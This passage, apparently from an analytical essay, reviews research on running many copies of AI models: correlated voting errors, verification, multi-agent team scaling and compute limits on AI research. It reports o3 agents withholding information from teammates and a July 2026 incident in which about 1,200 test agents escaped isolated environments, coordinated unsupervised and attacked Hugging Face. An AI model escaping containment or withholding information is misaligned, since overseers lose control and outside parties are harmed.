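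Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, but somewhat newer ones show the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 items, 100 people had already chosen an answer, and Kohli treated the majority's choice as correct. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that the vote would have been right on 94% if the models had made errors at the same rates but independently.

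Some of those errors are debatable, because people disagreed about many of the items. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models counted as only 2.7 independent models. Kohli estimates an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 for groups of people across three sets of items. These human estimates are rough because they come from drawing answers at random from the pool, not from following individual people.

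The pattern also appears in law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models a multiple-choice test. On questions that some models got wrong, those models picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

These comparisons are all between different models. Copies of one model are more alike, but they can still answer the same question differently because a model chooses its words partly at random. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, found an error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. At a correlation of 0.68, any number of copies is equivalent to at most 1.5 independent ones, although part of that correlation arises because some questions are hard for all models.

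### The same ideas

Copies that have the same good idea also waste effort, which lowers λ. In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues had a language model generate several thousand research ideas and found that most repeated others. Most of the students' ideas in Kornish and Ulrich's experiment were distinct, but each group submitted only a few hundred.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied more than 70 models on 100 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. They collected 50 answers from each model to each request and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with identical answers scoring 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto word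 for word.

Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests, which score 0.1 to 0.2 for similarity, as a reference point. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They found that answers to the same request scored about 0.7 even when they expressed different ideas, and that 20 to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. The proportion above 0.8 was two to three times as high in the original data, so those answers were still more alike than a shared request explains, but by much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested.

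Neither study shows whether models are more alike than people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that AI had written most of what they received.

Asked for a metaphor about time, 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned a river in 604 of 750 answers. Answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics tested, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Still, a company that wanted 750 different metaphors would have spent most of its money on answers that repeated the river comparison.

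### Finding an answer and recognising it

Many attempts are far more useful when there is a way to check them. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of designing a seal that works, independently of the others. The chance that at least one design works is 63% with 100 copies and 99% with 500. A reliable test can pick out the working design even if nearly every other attempt failed, but a vote among the copies would not select it, because only about 1% of them would have proposed it.

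In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues showed that sampling more answers from a model makes it more likely that at least one is correct. Liu's results show how much of this benefit is lost without a good checker. Liu had one model, Qwen3-235B, answer each question 12 times and compared ways of choosing among the answers.

| How the final answer was chosen | Competition maths, 30 problems | Graduate-level science, 198 questions |
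|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| One model scores the answers | 30.0% | 26.3% |
| Perfect checker | 56.7% | 53.0% |

A perfect checker would have scored about 20 percentage points higher than the vote. On the science questions, part of this gap is luck, because they are multiple-choice and a model that guesses often enough will eventually pick the right option. The maths problems don't have this weakness, but there are only 30 of them.

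Liu reports that accuracy from voting levels off at about eight answers. On the maths problems, voting got 11 problems right with 12 answers each and 13 right with 32. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) found that voting is nearly perfect when most of a model's answers to a question are right. A trained checker adds nothing in those cases, but it helps when the right answer is in the minority. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) examines three sources of evidence for rejecting the majority's answer when it is wrong: more reasoning by the same model, programs that compute the answer, and a second model.

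In the middle row of Liu's table, scoring the answers did worse than counting them, which suggests that a copy is a poor checker of another copy's work. Models can also judge similar models too generously. In Goel and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model was right 51% of the time and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

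Repeated checks fail in the same way as repeated votes. In the earlier example, 90 of the 190 seal designs that passed a first test didn't work. If 45 of those 90 had passed because of a flaw that every copy overlooks, they would also pass every further test by a copy. No more than 69% of the approved designs would work, however many copies tested them. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that adding AI judges with shared blind spots can make the group more likely to accept a wrong answer. It also reports that stronger models produce more wrong answers that get past a fixed check, so a checker's error rate needs measuring again whenever the model it checks changes.

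A checker with different training can catch some of these errors. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes AI agents that tried to solve an open problem in mathematics while Gemini and GPT models checked their proofs. On three of 12 occasions, the GPT checker rejected a false solution that the Gemini checker approved, once as "mathematically rigorous, complete". The GPT checker alone would have been enough here, but nobody could have known that in advance.

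How much copies gain from many attempts therefore depends on how easily the work can be checked. Software tests and formal proofs can often be run quickly, whereas the pump maker's test rig takes a week for each design. Research ideas are harder still to check, and for many of them the only good check is to run the experiment. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of automated research, concludes that AI still can't judge reliably whether an idea is new, and that promising ideas often get weaker once someone implements them.

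### Making copies differ

The easiest ways to try to make the copies' mistakes less alike are to reword the question or to make the model choose its words more randomly. In Kohli's test, neither made a noticeable difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

| Change | Effective number of Kohli's nine models |
|---|---|
| None | 2.18 |
| Different wording | 2.17 |
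| More random choice of words | 2.17 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1.94 |

Prompts have a larger effect on open-ended answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative wordings of the prompt, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling images. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea made up about 35% of the answers they could classify, down from 48%. By one measure, the poet prompt more than tripled the spread of the answers. But the effective number of ideas (the number of equally common ideas that would give the same variety) rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. Much of the added variety may have been in how the answers were phrased.

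*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies on seven tasks, with up to 16 agents voting on each answer. The agents ran on three small models.

| Agents | Best accuracy with any number of agents | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 65.5% | 16 |
| Same model, different roles | 66.0% | 8 |
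| Different models, same role | 71.5% | 4 |
| Different models and roles | 76.9% | 2 |

Roles such as "expert mathematician" helped little on their own but helped a great deal when combined with different models. The benefit of mixing models may be overstated, because Yang and colleagues compared the mixture with the average of the three models instead of the best one. Larger models may also respond differently.

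Liu found a large gain from mixing much stronger models. A group of four models that each answered once got 21 of the 30 maths problems right, while one model that answered 32 times got 13. Part of the gain may have come from the other models being better at maths. But when Liu compared groups of equal size and accuracy, the mixed group was still ahead by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points, or about four or five problems.

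These results seem to conflict with Kohli's, where combining models from seven developers did no better than using the best model alone. The kind of question probably explains much of the difference. A maths problem has many possible wrong answers, so models that fail in different ways rarely agree, and agreement is a good sign that an answer is right. Kohli's models chose from only two or three options. Liu's four models never all gave the same wrong answer to a competition problem, but they did on 3% of the science questions, for instance by all using the unit that textbooks usually assume. Even in Liu's study, voting didn't beat the strongest model when the models differed greatly in ability.

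Counting votes more cleverly does not make up for having voters that are too similar. Kohli tried giving more weight to accurate models and estimating each model's typical errors. The reliable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual vote and a vote among independent voters, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights.

Separate training helps more than rewording, but Liu's correlations suggest that it has limits too. If a company ran as many copies as it liked of one model, with a correlation of 0.68 between copies, they would count as at most 1.5 independent workers. Adding a second model, with a correlation of 0.47 between copies of different models, would raise this limit to 1.7. Ten such models would raise it to 2.0, and an unlimited number to 2.1. To gain much more, the company would need models that differ more from each other than today's do.

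Trammell thinks a team of copies could eventually have a wider range of approaches than a human team, because developers can alter a neural network far more easily than anyone can alter a brain. They could train copies further on different material, or let each keep learning from its own work. He accepts that copies are much less diverse than people now, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

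Today's models are weak evidence against this, because developers have trained them mainly to be accurate and have had little reason to make them fail in different ways. The differences would also have to be useful, since a copy that disagrees with the others because it is worse at the job adds little. Yang and colleagues found the highest accuracy where agents varied more in their correct reasoning than in their mistakes. Goel and colleagues call it an open problem to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

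## Experiments that vary the number of AI agents

The most direct way to measure the returns to copies is to give the same problem to different numbers of them. Researchers usually do this with AI agents, which are copies of a language model that use tools and work through a task in many steps. Such an experiment measures different things depending on how total computing power changes with the number of agents. If ten agents each get as much computing power as a single agent had, the experiment measures what a company gains by paying for nine more. Having the ten share the single agent's computing power instead tests whether dividing the work helps. In that case, equally good results are still useful if the ten agents finish sooner.

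### Single agents and small teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. The members of an independent team never communicate, and the system simply joins their outputs. A centralised team has an orchestrator, an agent that divides up the task and checks the results. The members of a decentralised team debate each other, and a hybrid team has both an orchestrator and direct discussion. The study tested 260 combinations of these setups with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. The last two columns of the table give the change in success rate relative to one agent.

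| Task | Success rate of one agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on websites | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. A single agent worked through news and company filings in turn and made little progress on either. In a centralised team, three agents separately examined the news, the filings and the effects on the company's operations, and an orchestrator combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks, by contrast, are short sequences of steps. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, laid out the stone and crafted the wall. In a centralised team, one agent researched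 the recipe and another checked an inventory that all the agents could already see, so only the third agent's work was necessary. Messages between the agents used up much of the budget.

Kim and colleagues propose a rule that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule was right for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the two software benchmarks (bug fixing and command-line tasks). The averages in the table fit it less well. Debate still helped slightly on the office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 63% of the time, and the best team gained almost nothing on the command-line tasks, where a single agent succeeded only 34% of the time. The statistical term that tests the rule is also no longer significant once the analysis accounts for having only six sets of tasks. How well a task divides seems to be a better guide to whether a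 team will help.

It is unclear whether the teams had the same computing power as the single agents. Kim and colleagues say that they matched the total number of tokens. But single agents and centralised teams succeeded about equally often overall (46.6% and 46.3%), and single agents had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so the centralised teams must have used about three times as many tokens. Perhaps the budget was an upper limit that single agents seldom reached. Extra computing power may then explain some of the teams' gain in financial analysis, but it makes their losses in Minecraft look worse.

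The share of tasks that failed rose from 53% for single agents to 63% for independent teams. The paper's much larger figure, that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, is an estimate of the extra effort that coordination failures caused, based on records of the agents' work.

Most of the 260 combinations differ in team organisation rather than team size. In a smaller test, Kim and colleagues ran 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 agents on two Gemini models. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best with seven agents and worse with nine. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer agents when they debated, and its gains shrank beyond five agents when they had an orchestrator. The peak at seven is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that each agent's share of a fixed budget becomes too small beyond three or four agents. That conclusion comes from a formula fitted to small teams, which predicts that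 ten agents would need about 157 turns for a task that takes one agent seven turns.

### Eight agents, and up to 32

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested every group size from one to eight agents, with all the agents in a group running on the same model. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading everything said so far, and the first agent then wrote the final answer. Small models did worse in groups than alone. With larger models (about 70 billion parameters), accuracy typically rose to a peak and then declined as the group grew.

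A long conversation can confuse a model by itself, so Li and colleagues repeated the test with filler text that made every conversation equally long. Accuracy still followed an inverted U. In algebra, it went from 61% with two agents to 73% with four and 65% with eight. But each subject had only 17 questions, which the agents answered three times, so those percentages represent 31, 37 and 33 right answers out of 51. Differences of four to six answers are too small to locate a peak. The decline is more convincing in one of their reasoning tests, where Llama-3.1-70B got 14 fewer answers right with eight agents than with one.

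Li and colleagues also claim the inverted U only for groups that match or beat a single agent at two or more group sizes. This excludes groups that do worse from the start, so the inverted U is not a general law of team performance. Their main experiment did not hold computing power equal across group sizes. Token use rose with the square of the number of agents, so a group of eight used about four times as many tokens as a group of four.

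Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had between 1 and 32 agents write eight web applications with the Kimi K2 model. Tokens used per agent fell until there were about eight agents, then rose. Wu, Liang and Hu call eight agents the empirical optimum, but they did not measure how good the agents' work was.

Tokens per agent is a poor measure of efficiency, because each agent in a larger team may do less. If one agent uses 10,000 tokens to write a program and eight agents use 40,000 to write the same program, each of the eight uses only 5,000, but the team uses four times as many in total. In the experiment, total token use rose with every increase in team size, so a single agent used the fewest tokens. Beyond eight agents, total token use grew faster than the number of agents. Without the quality and finishing time for each team size, we can't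 tell whether the extra agents were worth the extra tokens.

In a separate test, Wu and colleagues tried a structured team based on Brooks's idea of organising programmers like a surgical team, with a few specialists working around a coordinator. Across five web applications, the structured team completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an earlier system whose agents also have fixed roles. It also used four times as many tokens and took almost six times as long, so the improvement may not be due to its structure. In a comparison with Claude Code, which represented the single-agent approach, the structured team completed 86% of the functions and Claude Code completed 82%. Both used about the same number of tokens, but the structured team took a third longer.

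### From 10 agents to 20

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) made cooperation as easy as possible. Ten agents, all running on the same model, play employees who hold different pieces of information. Each has two tasks at a time, and each task requires four pieces, most of which other agents hold. Agents lose nothing by sending information, and the instructions tell everyone to maximise the group's revenue. A simple program completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds by always requesting the information it needs, always answering requests and promptly submitting finished work.

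They then doubled the number of agents but kept the number of rounds the same, so total computing power could roughly double too. The table's output elasticities are calculated from the number of tasks completed.

| Model | Tasks with 10 agents | Tasks with 20 agents | Output elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 27 | 1.2 |
| o3 | 34 | 73 | 1.1 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 187 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 293 | 0.86 |
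| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 108 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75 | 121 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 204 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 82 | −0.05 |
| Simple program | 204 | 400 | 0.97 |

Returns diminished for six of the eight models, and the two exceptions completed the fewest tasks. The figures for GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are very imprecise. Most of the elasticities are still high, as expected when every agent has its own tasks. Doubling the number of agents reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's returns only a little, although its agents sent 4.3 messages per completed task instead of 3.1.

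Yadav and colleagues describe a much steeper decline, with the efficiency of Gemini 2.5 Pro falling from 99.8% to 73.2%, but these two numbers measure different things. The figure for 10 agents is the share of tasks they submitted out of those they had all the information for. The figure for 20 agents equals the number of completed tasks divided by 400, roughly the most that 20 agents could complete. Using the second calculation for both, efficiency fell from 80.5% to 73.2%. The paper's figures on how often agents answered requests may also be unreliable. For all eight models and the simple program, the rate with 20 agents is 85% of the rate with 10, which is very unlikely if both are measurements.

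The main experiment with 10 agents casts doubt on Dwarkesh Patel's expectation that copies in a fully automated company will naturally work for a common goal. The copies of o3 completed only 17% as many tasks as the simple program, partly because they withheld information from each other. One described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although there was nothing to bargain for. When the system answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95% of the program's output, so it could do the rest of the work. A small bonus for sharing nearly tripled its output. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 shared readily without a bonus.

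### Two agents that wrote the same code

Willing agents can still waste effort if they don't know what the others are about to do. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from CORAL, a research system in which agents choose their own experiments and share notes. Four agents were rewriting an XML-reading program in assembly language, a notation close to the instructions a processor runs.

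One agent raised the best score from 8.42 to 8.74 by adding a check for duplicate attributes. Two minutes later, a second agent submitted a nearly identical check and also scored 8.74. It had read the shared record of attempts only at the start of its session, before the first agent submitted. Both agents noticed the overlap and identified the same next step, a check on reserved names. The second agent then posted a note to claim that step, but the first had last read the notes before the claim appeared. Both wrote the check and scored 9.79, so they had duplicated two features within 13 minutes.

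In Zhang and colleagues' own system, an agent called the Advisor reads a summary of all results and assigns each worker a specific experiment. To test whether this helps, they saved a run on the XML program partway through and continued it several times, with and without assignments, using another 100 million tokens each time. From the first saved point, the score rose by an average of 2.66 points with assignments and 0.42 without. From a later point, it rose by 2.44 with assignments and 1.16 without. The second task was to make a small program for a chip run faster. There, removing the assignments reduced progress by 11% from one starting point and 46% from another. The smaller of these differences could easily be chance, because each average comes from three runs.

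In one run without assignments, the Advisor proposed three different features, but the system withheld the proposals from the workers. All three workers started from the same code and independently added the same feature, and none improved the score. In each of the two other runs, the three workers also chose the same feature as each other. If they had chosen at random among three features, all three would have picked the same one in only one run in nine on average. The feature may have been the obvious next step, but only one worker needed to add it.

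The Advisor used less than 0.6% of the tokens. The coordinator in SwarmResearch, a rival system, used 8 to 11%, largely because it repeatedly reread its own long history. The coordinator chose which earlier work each agent should build on and what context to share, but it was instructed not to assign specific ideas. On the XML program, the Advisor's team scored 31.3, SwarmResearch 24.6 and CORAL 12.1. On a task about the programming language Lua, the Advisor's team scored 96, CORAL 91 and SwarmResearch 65. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the test with assignments removed, because Zhang and colleagues mostly ran each system once per task and the systems differ in much more than how they assign work.

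Agents that run for longer do not always do more work. In one CORAL run on a program for graphics chips, the last improvement came after 231 million tokens, but the run continued to a billion tokens. The agents repeatedly declared their solutions optimal, and they used no tools in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions.

### From one worker to 15

Zhang and colleagues also ran their own system with 1, 3, 7 and 15 workers, all using GPT-5.5, and gave every team the same total number of tokens. The chip score is the number of processor cycles, so lower is better. The software score is an average over four large programming tasks, and higher is better.

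| Workers | Chip task: cycles | Chip task: hours | Software tasks: score | Software tasks: hours per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,109 | 98.1 | 41.2 | 62.1 |
| 3 | 1,112 | 39.0 | 50.4 | 22.6 |
| 7 | 1,113 | 18.3 | 44.5 | 14.4 |
| 15 | 1,107 | 14.8 | 46.1 | 8.5 |

Fifteen workers matched the result of one on the chip task and finished 6.6 times as fast. On the software tasks, they finished 7.3 times as fast with a somewhat higher average score. If output is measured by speed, the elasticity is about 0.7 in both cases. On the chip task, most of the speedup came from the first seven workers, and going from 7 to 15 made the work only 1.2 times as fast.

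The software scores are too erratic to show which team size gives the best results. When translating a program from Dart to Haskell, teams of 1, 3, 7 and 15 scored 14.8, 45.2, 18.1 and 38.1. Team size is unlikely to explain that pattern, and each figure comes from a single run. On the Lua task, a single worker did best.

A shorter experiment would have made the larger team look worse. After a quarter of the tokens had been used, one worker's program for the chip needed 1,151 cycles and the seven workers' program needed 1,488, but this gap had almost disappeared by the end. A company that tests a large team only briefly may therefore reject it too soon.

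These figures also allow a rough comparison over a fixed time. Three workers used a quarter of the software budget in an average of 7.4 hours per task, while 15 workers used all of it in an average of 8.5 hours. With five times as many workers and four times as many tokens, the larger team scored higher on all four tasks.

| Task | 3 workers, a quarter of the tokens | 15 workers, all the tokens |
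|---|---|---|
| Dart to Haskell | 15.4 | 38.1 |
| Git to Zig | 20.4 | 24.8 |
| XML program to assembly | 18.8 | 31.9 |
| Lua compiler | 80.2 | 89.6 |

The average score rose 37%, from 33.7 to 46.1. This shows that a laboratory that needs results quickly can gain from a larger team even when the additional workers are less productive than the first few. The increase can't be read as an elasticity of research output, because a point may be much harder to gain at the top of the scale than at the bottom.

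In all of these tasks, a program scores each attempt. Zhang and colleagues did not test goals that are vague or slow to evaluate, such as designing a pump that has to run on a test rig for a week.

### Hundreds and thousands of agents

In a 2025 experiment described by Li and colleagues, Chen Qian and colleagues expanded a system called MacNet to hundreds or thousands of agents. MacNet arranges its agents in a network and passes information only locally, so no agent has to read everything the others write. As the number of agents grew, performance followed a logistic curve, rising slowly, then quickly, and then leveling off. Kim and colleagues cite another paper that found no universal pattern of this kind, so the curve may not apply to other tasks.

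Other large groups of agents have produced impressive results, but without comparisons to show how much the number of agents mattered. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe two examples in mathematics. In August 2026, Anthropic reported progress on the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain points of a function all lie on one line. An unreleased version of Claude proved that more than 66% of them do, up from about 42%. It generated more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about 60 other agents and wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics. A later proof by a different method confirmed the result.

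OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow, announced the following month, used about 10,000 agents and 130 billion output tokens over 88 hours. If every agent ran the whole time, their combined running time was about 100 years. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that a customer would have paid between several million and about ten million dollars for it.

Neither account includes a run with fewer agents, so it is unknown whether 1,000 agents would have found the same proof, or whether 60 would have found it in a few months. The closest comparison is the work of Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who spent about a year on related problems with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They proved similar results for two other systems of fluid equations and published them the day before OpenAI's announcement. This suggests that a much smaller team could get results in this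 field, but the problems were different and two experts supplied ideas. Buckmaster says OpenAI started its run after hearing of their progress, while OpenAI says his Codex prompts did not influence the run.

The largest group of AI agents known to have organised itself formed without permission in July 2026, during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI. The agents turned a service outside their isolated environments into a message board. Investigators counted about 1,200 agents on it, of which about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that hundreds of agents can coordinate for days without human direction, but not whether 700 achieved more than 70 would have.

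### The gap between small teams and swarms

Apart from MacNet, the largest team with measured results in these experiments had 20 agents. The groups of about 60, 1,200 and 10,000 had no smaller group for comparison. Any estimate of what the thousandth copy adds must therefore use MacNet's curve or extend a curve from small teams by a factor of 50, and the curves for small teams differ. Performance peaked at four to seven agents in some tests of discussion and debate, but 15 workers with separate assignments were still faster than seven.

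Stronger models could move the peak in either direction. Li and colleagues found that only their larger models gained from working in groups, which suggests that better models work together better. The 45% rule of Kim and colleagues implies that better models gain less from teams, because they succeed more often alone and leave less for a team to add. Apart from Zhang and colleagues, these researchers used models from 2025 or earlier, so the experiments don't show which way newer models move the peak. Zhang and colleagues repeated few of their long runs because a single one could cost hundreds to thousands of dollars. Cost may also explain why few tests give 10, 100 and 1,000 agents the same research problem for the same number of hours.

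## Computing power for experiments as a limit on AI researchers

Researchers test an idea for a better training method by training a model with it and measuring the result. These experiments use the same kind of chips that run the copies, whereas the pump maker could not have used its copies' computers to test pumps. If a laboratory's stock of chips is fixed, each added copy leaves fewer chips for experiments and more copies to share them.

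Experiments already use a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing on experiments and 10% on the final training of models it released. The paper found no data on the share of research spending that goes on running AI models as researchers.

### One more copy or one more experiment

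Suppose a laboratory has 100 chips. It uses 20 to run copies of an AI researcher, one per chip, and 80 for experiments. The table shows what happens as the laboratory moves chips from experiments to copies. It uses the earlier formula for copies and equipment, with experiments in place of equipment.

| Copies | Experiment chips per copy | Research output, σ = 1 | Research output, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
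| 20 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 33 | 2 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 80 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.47 |

When the equipment was fixed, an extra copy always increased output under this formula, if only slightly. Here, extra copies eventually reduce output because they take chips from experiments. The best number of copies is 50 with σ at 1 and 33 with σ at 0.5. At the best number, one more chip adds as much to output when used for an experiment as when used to run a copy. More efficient models reduce the conflict. If one chip could run two copies, the laboratory could keep 50 copies and free 25 chips for experiments.

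Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* (2025) argues that adding copies of an AI researcher would not speed up research unless the copies have better ideas than the best human researchers. Chips cost a leading laboratory billions of dollars, far more than any researcher's salary, so a laboratory with idle chips would hire more people. Its researchers should therefore already have more ideas than they can test, and a new researcher's idea is worth testing only if it is better than the one it displaces. The magazine quotes a guess by Sholto Douglas, then at Google DeepMind, that work on the Gemini models would go perhaps five times as fast with ten times the computing power. That implies that the elasticity of research speed with respect to computing power is about 0.7. If doubling both staff and computing power doubles research speed, the elasticity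 for labour is about 0.3, the low end of the range in Redwood Research's model.

This argument treats researchers mainly as a source of ideas, but copies also write code, find bugs and analyse results. OpenAI's growing use of research chips for internal coding suggests that it considers this work worth some lost experiments. The case for running many copies to find new ideas is weaker. According to *Does AI speed up research?*, as of March 2026 an agent could improve leading algorithms about as much as a professional could in a week, but running it twice did not produce two weeks' worth of improvement.

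### Estimates from laboratories' spending

The best number of copies depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research labour and computing power for experiments. Lacking estimates closer to AI research, people have used ones from manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an argument by Epoch AI that relies on Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for American factories.

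Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate from AI companies. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Like Oberfield and Raval, they infer σ from how the mix of inputs changes with relative prices. If each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and computing for the research it wanted to do, then

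ln(research computing per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage/price of computing)

A regression on the 27 observations gave a σ of 2.58, so labour and computing would be strong substitutes.

But larger models may need larger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu tried a second version, which measures research computing by the number of experiments it could run on models as large as the company's latest. This version put σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Their standard error, which allows for guesswork in the data, implies a 95% confidence interval that reaches about 0.7.

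An example with round numbers shows how the same history can produce both estimates of σ. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages while a laboratory's staff grows 2.5-fold and its research computing and largest training run both grow 1,000-fold. Computing per employee has then risen 400-fold. Since 10^2.6 is about 400, σ appears to be 2.6. But a full-size experiment now needs 1,000 times as much computing at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much relative to wages. The laboratory runs the same number of these experiments as before, which is 0.4 times as many per employee. Since 100^0.2 is about 2.5, σ now appears to be 0.2. Experiments per employee fell little compared with the rise in their cost, which suggests that staff could not replace them.

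The number of full-size experiments stays the same in this example because it does in Whitfill and Wu's data. Their only figure for research computing came from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, which made the number of full-size experiments constant by assumption. They acknowledge that this could make their second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing, unless much of the reported training was experimental.

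The other data are weak too. The headcounts include product and operations staff, many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu partly guessed which chips each company used. The result for raw computing also depends on how they calculate its price.

| Version of the analysis | σ, raw computing | σ, full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
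| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The estimates in the last column are all close to zero or below it, but they all assume a constant number of experiments. Whitfill and Wu also point out that if the raw-computing version were correct, adding the size of the company's training runs to the regression should not have changed σ. All the estimates describe hiring people, so they don't show whether faster or more capable researchers could replace experiments.

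Newer work has not settled the matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote in September 2026, calls their earlier findings inconclusive and offers no new estimate. Tadepalli leaves experiments out of his model and suggests them as a topic for future research. By contrast, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that computing power for experiments is the only input to better algorithms, in which case adding copies would achieve nothing. It makes this assumption partly to simplify the model.

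### Getting more out of each experiment

Extra copies could reduce the number of experiments a laboratory needs by making each one more useful. If a third of its experiments fail because of bugs, copies that caught every bug in advance would raise the number of useful results by half. Copies could also watch each run and stop it as soon as the result was clear. These gains are limited by how much computing power the laboratory was wasting.

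Choosing better experiments could achieve more. If one experiment in 20 finds an improvement, and copies could predict results well enough to raise that to one in four, the same chips would produce five times as many improvements. Inference Magazine points out that predicting results better would raise output without more experiments, but also suggests that the most experienced researchers may already choose about as well as anyone could.

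Smaller experiments offer the largest potential savings in computing power. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicted the full-size result, a laboratory could run 1,000 tests with the computing power needed for one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu include this in their second version but assume that the benefit stays constant. If copies became better than people at drawing conclusions from small tests, more labour would in effect allow more experiments.

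However, some methods work only in large models. A researcher interviewed by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This method works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. Douglas adds that methods that help small models can harm large ones.

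*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that better algorithms reduced the computing power needed to train a model by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest. Over five years, those rates would compound to factors of about 8 and 98, respectively. A laboratory that measured only small models would have missed most of this progress. But the estimate does not show whether researchers needed large experiments to find the improvements, because they might have found them on small models and then gained more from them on large ones.

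### What AI researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 copies replaced each employee, and that each copy thought 30 times as fast as a person. Most named the time experiments take as the main limit on progress. The table's last three columns give the researchers' guesses of how much each improvement alone would speed up the experimental part of a project.

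| Researcher | Overall AI progress | No bugs | Better design | Smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5–3 times | 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.05 times |
| 2 | 3.3 times | 1.5–2 times | less than from fixing bugs | more than from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2–5 times | 2–4 times | 10 times |
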